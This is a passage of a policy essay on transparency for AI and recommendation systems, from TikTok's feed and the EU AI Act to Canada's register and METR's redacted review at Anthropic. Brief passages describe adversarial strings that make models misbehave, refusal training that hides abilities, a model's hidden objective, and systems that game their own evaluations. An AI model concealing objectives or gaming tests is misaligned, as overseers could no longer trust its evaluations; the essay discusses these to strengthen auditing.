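The case against TikTok examines more closely how a feed works. In 2026 the Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against the company, on addictive design in February, minors' accounts in July and "rabbit holes" in November. The November findings concern runs of similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called these findings the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

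The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). In the invented example, this would mean cutting the weight for finishing a video to zero, which would put the guitar lesson first and the street fight last. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can respond before the Commission makes a final decision. The Commission could then fine the company up to 6% of its annual revenue.

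The public can understand this demand and argue about it. Whether it would reduce the harm needs to be tested, since a model that learned from likes alone might still send a sad teenager more sad videos.

### Changing the owner

The United States tried to control TikTok by changing who owned it. A 2024 law required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the American business or have the app removed from app stores. The law also barred the business from working with ByteDance to run the recommendation algorithm after a sale. Legislators feared that the Chinese government could collect Americans' data or influence what they watched. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the concern about data collection, without relying on the concern about influence.

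A joint venture took over TikTok's algorithm for American users in January 2026. The software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX each own 15% of the venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The venture licenses the algorithm from ByteDance and is supposed to retrain it on American users' data, while Oracle is supposed to keep it secure.

A sale can remove a foreign government's influence over an algorithm, which helps if that influence was the problem. But the licence makes the separation less complete than the law's wording suggests, and the new owners can choose the weights as privately as ByteDance did. The prospective owners also needed the president's approval, because the law lets the president decide whether a sale meets its terms. Researchers would need records of the feed from before and after the sale to find out whether the new ownership changed what Americans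 see, but the sale gave them no right to those records.

### Choice, free expression and the state

One objection to regulating feeds is that people choose what they watch. Users decide whom to follow, and they spend more time on Twitter when the algorithm selects their posts. Milli and colleagues also cite YouTube studies that found people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, not through recommendations. This is good evidence against blaming the algorithm for everything people watch. But people can keep watching something they say they would prefer to see less of, and a platform that rewards only viewing time ignores that preference. Regulation that gives users control over the weights would increase their choice.

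Free expression is a harder problem. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that US officials describe the DSA as censorship. This is a weak criticism of the fine against X, because checkmarks, advertising records and access for researchers have little to do with which opinions people may express. It is a stronger criticism of the finding on TikTok, because most of the videos in question are legal and a regulator wants people to see fewer of them in a row.

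American law may protect some rankings as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression, much like an editor's choices. It did not decide whether that protection covers a feed based only on users' behaviour. If such feeds are not protected, a legislature would have more freedom to regulate a formula that ranks posts by viewing time than a platform's decision to favour a particular opinion.

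A government that can change a feed to protect teenagers could also change it to promote its own views. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since 2022, require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations, but also to promote "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy".

The safest rules apply to every video, regardless of its content. For example, a rule that viewing time may not count towards the score, at least as worded, treats a government's supporters and critics alike. A rule against showing too many sad videos is riskier because somebody has to decide what is sad, and they might include a protest song. Even a rule that ignores content will help some creators and harm others, as the guitar lesson and the street fight show, so a regulator should publish its reasons and let a court review them.

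### Who should choose the weights

The case for requiring that power be explainable to citizens is stronger for recommendation systems than for lending or intelligence. Publishing the weights would not expose an applicant's finances or warn a surveillance target. Creators might try to exploit the weights, but they already study what the feed rewards, and Twitter published its weights in 2023. Lazar's demand for an account of the rules is also easiest to meet for recommendation systems, because people can read the rules separately from the predictions.

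Proof that a recommendation system performs well is a weak substitute for understanding it, because people don't agree on what a feed should achieve. A citizens' assembly of the kind Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes could discuss that question after a morning of explanation.

Institutions are still necessary, because no viewer can see a pattern across millions of feeds. Regulators should be able to run experiments inside the platforms, similar to those on X but with larger samples, and publish the results for the public to judge. They would also have to confirm that a platform uses the weights it publishes. The cryptographic tools that Kroll and colleagues describe could help, though a platform that ranks billions of posts a day might only be able to use them on a random sample.

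## What transparency would have to provide

A viewer, a musician and a regulator could all use a feed's published weights, but most information about AI systems is useful to far fewer people. A useful transparency law would therefore specify who must have access to which information, and what action they can take once they have it.

### Who needs to find out what

| Audience | What they must be able to find out | In what form | From whom | What they can then do |
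|---|---|---|---|---|
| People affected by a decision | That a system played a part, which facts it used, all the main reasons, and what would change the result | A short letter in plain language that names a contact | The organisation that made the decision | Correct the facts, or ask someone with the authority to change the decision |
| Courts | What happened in one case, which version of the model was in use, and who approved it | Saved inputs, settings and records, with an expert to explain them | The organisation and its suppliers, under a court order | Overturn the decision, award compensation or stop an unlawful use |
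| Specialist examiners | Whether the system works as its developer claims, and who bears its errors | Access to the system, documents, data and staff | The developer and the organisation that uses the system | Publish their findings and, if they work for a regulator, order changes |
| Citizens and their legislators | Which systems exist, what they are for, who authorised them, how often they fail, and what examiners found | A public register, yearly figures and examiners' reports | Public bodies, companies and examiners | Campaign, vote, change the law or refuse a use |

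The last column matters most, because each audience can act only within its own row. A woman refused by the invented lender could use her letter to get a missed payment recorded by mistake removed. But only an examiner with everyone's applications could find the gap in approval rates between men and women, and only a legislature could decide how large a gap the law should allow.

When one row provides less, another has to provide more. An intelligence agency can't write to the people it watches, so examiners need more access there than they would at a bank. A video platform doesn't need to explain each omission to each viewer, but it owes the public a fuller account of its ranking formula.

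### How much an examiner can see

The examiners' row is the hardest to write into law because "access" can mean very different things. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguish four main levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*.

| Access level | What the examiner sees | What the examiner can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only ("black-box") | The system's responses to inputs the examiner chooses | That a particular failure exists, and how common it is in a sample |
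| Some internal information ("grey-box") | For example, the probability the model gave to each possible next word | The same, with a faster search for failures |
| The full model ("white-box") | Weights and activations, with the ability to retrain the model | How the model fails under much stronger attacks, what it represents internally, and whether abilities its developer tried to remove can return |
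| Documents and data ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, the developer's own test results, and details of how people use the system | Where a problem came from, what the developer knew, and what it did about it |

The fourth level is separate from the other three. An examiner could have every document and no access to the model, or the reverse.

Access to the weights helps because an examiner can calculate where a model is fragile instead of guessing. Suppose the lender's model uses 200 facts about each applicant. An examiner who sees only scores can find the fact that matters most by changing one at a time, which takes 201 runs per applicant, including the original. With the weights, a standard calculation gives the effect of a tiny change in each of the 200 facts, using about as much computation as a few runs. The difference is far greater for a language model, where the number of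 possible inputs is practically unlimited. Casper and colleagues add that this kind of search finds strings of apparent gibberish that make a model misbehave, which a person typing questions would be very unlikely to find.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this may hide an ability without removing it, and retraining the model on a small number of harmful examples can bring it back. An examiner who can retrain the model can check for hidden abilities before a customer or someone who steals the model finds them.

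Casper and colleagues also give an example of evidence that a behavior is absent, in this case a chatbot pandering to users' politics. Testing the chatbot's answers can show only that it didn't pander in the cases tested. It would be stronger evidence if no probe could predict from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, because a model can hardly tailor its answers to information it doesn't represent. This still wouldn't be proof, since a better probe might succeed.

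A model's documentation and training data often reveal problems that tests miss. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. Records of who rated a model's answers during training may show that most raters came from one group, which helps testers decide which biases to look for.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least the weakest level of access, the system's outputs, because they are evidence about the system itself and documents may describe it inaccurately. The paper also observes that, leaving aside resources, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system. Treating outputs as the minimum is compatible with requiring more in some cases. A regulator could demand outputs and documents for every consequential system, and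 the full model only where the claim being checked requires it. For example, an auditor can compare a lender's refusal rates without seeing the model's weights. But in Anthropic's experiment with a hidden objective, the only team that failed to find the objective was the one limited to questioning the model.

### Keeping secrets while examiners work

Companies worry about leaks with good reason. Anyone who copies a frontier model's weights can run the model without its safeguards, and competitors would like to know how its developer trained it. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of protection.

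Technical protection keeps the weights on the developer's servers. Examiners send in their analyses and receive the results, so they can study the model's internals without copying it. They can first develop their methods on a mock version of the model and data. The developer must be careful which results it releases, because an examiner could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal numbers. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. They also say nobody has yet designed an interface that is comprehensive, flexible and secure.

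A simpler solution is to inspect the system in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly has more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, who visit nuclear facilities in person.

Legal protection depends on vetting the examiners. Financial auditors are trained in confidentiality and sign agreements they can be sued for breaking, and the law requires them to avoid conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues suggest that a company's own staff may be the greater risk, because AI developers constantly hire each other's staff. Examiners are still targets for attackers. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information.

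Courts can review secret material without making it public. In American patent cases, one side's experts often read the other side's source code on a computer with no internet connection, under an order not to share it. A judge ruling on a credit model could appoint an expert to examine it in the same way, hear the evidence in a closed session, and publish a judgment that leaves out the secret parts.

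A case about COMPAS shows what happens without such a review. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using the program in sentencing, although it could not verify the company's secret method (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). The court required written warnings about the program's limits and said the score must not decide a sentence. But a judge who reads such a warning still doesn't know what to be careful about.

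### What current laws require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to meeting the requirements in the examiners' row. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform businesses that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers. It can also demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. But the Act doesn't make such an examination a routine condition of release.

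The Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that score borrowers, to keep records, describe the systems' accuracy and limits to the organisations that use them, and design the systems so people can oversee them. The 2026 amendments postpone these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

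Article 14 includes a duty to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but Seth and Sankarapu noted that the Act sets no standard of accuracy for doing so. As it stands, a bank could comply by giving its staff a manual. A regulator could make the duty measurable by planting errors among real cases and requiring overseers to catch a set share of them. Catching 45 of 50, for example, could then count as evidence of compliance.

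California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report that states, among other things, how far outside evaluators were involved. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The duty to keep the full text is a good one because it preserves the redacted information for a court or a later investigator.

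New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Neither state's law requires a company to let an outsider examine its model. Both laws serve citizens and officials but do little for a person whose loan application a system has rejected. That person has to rely on the rights to an explanation in credit and data protection law.

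A training-data summary can meet a legal duty without informing most of its audience. The Commission's template asks large developers to list the top 10% of the internet domains they collected from, ranked by amount of content. A local newspaper outside the top 10% couldn't tell from the list whether the model was trained on its articles. A researcher could learn roughly what kind of material was used, but not how the developer filtered it or what the model learned from it.

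Voluntary disclosure varies widely. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclosed about their models. The average was about 40, down from 58 the year before, though the researchers had also revised their criteria. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's score suggests that commercial secrecy doesn't prevent most of the disclosures the index covers, although IBM has less to lose than a company building the most advanced models. Because the index measures whether companies publish information, a company could score well with information that nobody uses.

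### Canada's register

Public registers are meant for citizens. In November 2025 the Canadian government published one with 409 AI systems from 42 federal institutions. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read every entry for *Bureaucratic Silences*.

About 86% of the systems are for government employees, and many summarise, translate or search documents. About a fifth use personal information, and nearly a quarter of entries don't specify their data. The entries describe at length what the tools can do and how much time they save, but rarely explain how staff learn to use them, how often the tools are wrong or how a person reviews their output.

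This is a serious omission for systems that affect people directly. One tool at the border agency searches 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, and flags travellers and goods as high-risk. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in its entry about what officers do with a flag. A traveller can't tell whether an officer may ignore the flag or must carry out a search.

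Chinook, a tool officials have used to process visa and study permit applications, doesn't appear by name. The government may have left it out or listed it under another description, but either way, someone who has read about Chinook in the news won't find it by searching for its name. Das and colleagues also cite a count of 303 automated government tools, only 4% of which had a publicly available government assessment, although Canadian policy requires such assessments for many systems that help make decisions.

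Das and colleagues conclude that a register can appear to provide accountability while leaving people no way to contest anything. They studied the entries rather than the systems' performance, so some systems may have excellent safeguards that the entries don't mention. The register also made their criticism possible by giving them 409 entries to check for gaps. Canada could fill many of these gaps by adding four fields: how many people the system affects, how often it is wrong, how often staff overrule it, and whom to contact about a mistake.

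### What METR saw at Anthropic

Registers give everyone a little information, but a company can also give a few trusted people a great deal. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR access like an employee's. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see that material and report their evidence and conclusions.

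METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters because faster progress leaves less time to notice and correct problems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held around 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them.

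The public can check only part of the evidence. Scores on a set of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. Most of the evidence that might have settled which figure to believe was secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

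That reason deserves some weight, because if AI progress is already too fast to control, a report that taught every competitor how to speed up would make things worse. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and readers can't tell which motive is the real one. METR could at least disclose that redactions existed and list the kinds of evidence behind them, which included estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts.

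Outside access still changed what the public knew. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which put the central estimate just below two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress,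 citing what it expected of future models.

In May, METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic report for not adequately supporting its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. This is some evidence against *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which argues that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

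The point about authority is the strongest of the three, and METR's own account supports it. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access. For a separate review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. The company removed nothing, but an examiner who knows about a veto may write more cautiously.

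In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, METR employee Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible instead of asking for this much trust. Outside scientists could then form their own views and tell good evaluators from friendly ones. Competitors would also learn which safety methods work, since they can't easily share such details in private. The Anthropic assessment fell well short of this standard, though METR didn't choose the redactions.

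A law could narrow the gap by having an independent official, rather than the company, decide what to redact. The official would read the full report, remove anything dangerous or truly a trade secret, and set a date for releasing the rest. A second team of examiners could read the unredacted evidence and say whether they reached the same conclusion. Readers would still have to trust the official and the examiners, but they would no longer have to rely on a single evaluator whose access depends on the company it evaluates.

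### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for every frontier AI company to host embedded evaluators, whom he compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed requiring this by law. His plan also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his plan a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

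David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, using a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks has a point about costs, because a large developer might welcome a rule that its smaller rivals couldn't afford. A $5 million examination would take 0.05% of a company's annual revenue if it earns $10 billion, and 25% if it earns $20 million.

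Legislators can deal with this by exempting small companies, as California does with some of its duties, or by paying for examinations from a levy on the largest ones. A proposal isn't wrong just because its proposer might profit from it. Its merit depends on who would choose and pay the evaluators, and who could redact their reports or end their access. Anthropic chose METR and could do both of the latter, though METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. Sacks's criticism would be fair if a law required embedded evaluators but let each company pick its own, whereas moving these powers to a public body would leave Anthropic with less influence than it has now.

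### What transparency costs

Applicants may game a rule once they know it, but some gaming is harmless. If borrowers learn that a lender penalises debt and pay off their debts, the lender gets better borrowers. Gaming does damage when people change only the measurement, for example by moving debt to a relative's name. Regulators can keep the parts of a rule that can be gamed this way confidential and publish the rest. With frontier models, the greater danger is that a developer will train for a known test, so examiners need tests the developer hasn't seen.

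Security and trade secrets justify limits on who sees the evidence, but rarely justify withholding it from everyone outside the company. The protections that Casper and colleagues describe would require extra staff and cause delays. That burden seems modest for a model that millions of people use, but excessive for a tool that sorts a department's email.

Auditors captured by the companies they audit are harder to guard against, because the public can't easily tell a bad audit from a good one. X changed auditors after a critical report under the Digital Services Act. Having a regulator assign auditors and replace them on a fixed schedule would remove the incentive to be lenient. But so few people are qualified to examine frontier models that auditors might still be examining the work of friends and former colleagues.

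### Seeing and controlling

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made a more basic objection in *Seeing without knowing* (2018), that people too easily assume they can understand and govern a system if they can see it. Disclosure may have no effect if the people exposed are too powerful to be embarrassed. It can hide what matters among masses of documents, and it can leave individuals to read, understand and complain. The information disclosed also goes out of date as the system changes. They wanted people to examine the institutions, contracts and workers around a system as well as its code.

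Canada's register illustrates their point, as it lists hundreds of tools but hardly mentions the officers who use them. Robodebt also supports their argument, since warnings alone didn't end it. But the scheme would have been much harder to stop if nobody had known its averaging rule, which suggests a limit to the argument.

The audience table partly answers the objection by pairing each disclosure with a power to act on it. But no transparency rule can guarantee that anyone will use that power. A legislature that receives an excellent report may still do nothing.

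In a comparison of six arrangements for governing AI, Rost argues that the technology also limits what disclosure can achieve. He says disclosure can fix the opacity of a program like COMPAS, which is merely secret, but is less effective when a system can recognise and game its own evaluation. Even the full weights and training records are then not enough to resolve the opacity. He offers this as a hypothesis, based on his own ratings of a small sample in which the most capable systems also had the weakest institutions. The difficulty of testing frontier models makes the hypothesis plausible.

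### What the law can require now

Most of the table needs no scientific advance. Governments could already require:

- a letter with all the main reasons for a serious decision and the name of someone who can correct it;
- a register entry for every consequential public system, with error rates and figures on how often staff overrule it;
- saved inputs, settings and model versions for as long as people can sue;
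- access to outputs and documents for examiners whom the developer doesn't choose;
- secure access to the full model for examiners of the most powerful systems;
- a public list of what each redaction covers, with an independent decision on whether it is justified.

Other demands have to wait because nobody can yet certify that a frontier model has no hidden objective, state the rule a trillion-weight model used to refuse a loan, or show that a model's account of its own reasoning is faithful. If a law demanded these things today, companies would supply documents that appeared to comply but didn't contain the required information.

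Cotra thinks it is too early even to speak of "verification" for the most serious risks, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. She would have investigators gather evidence first and let standards develop from it. Legislators could do the same by requiring access and publication now, and waiting to issue safety certificates until examiners can explain what would count as failing.
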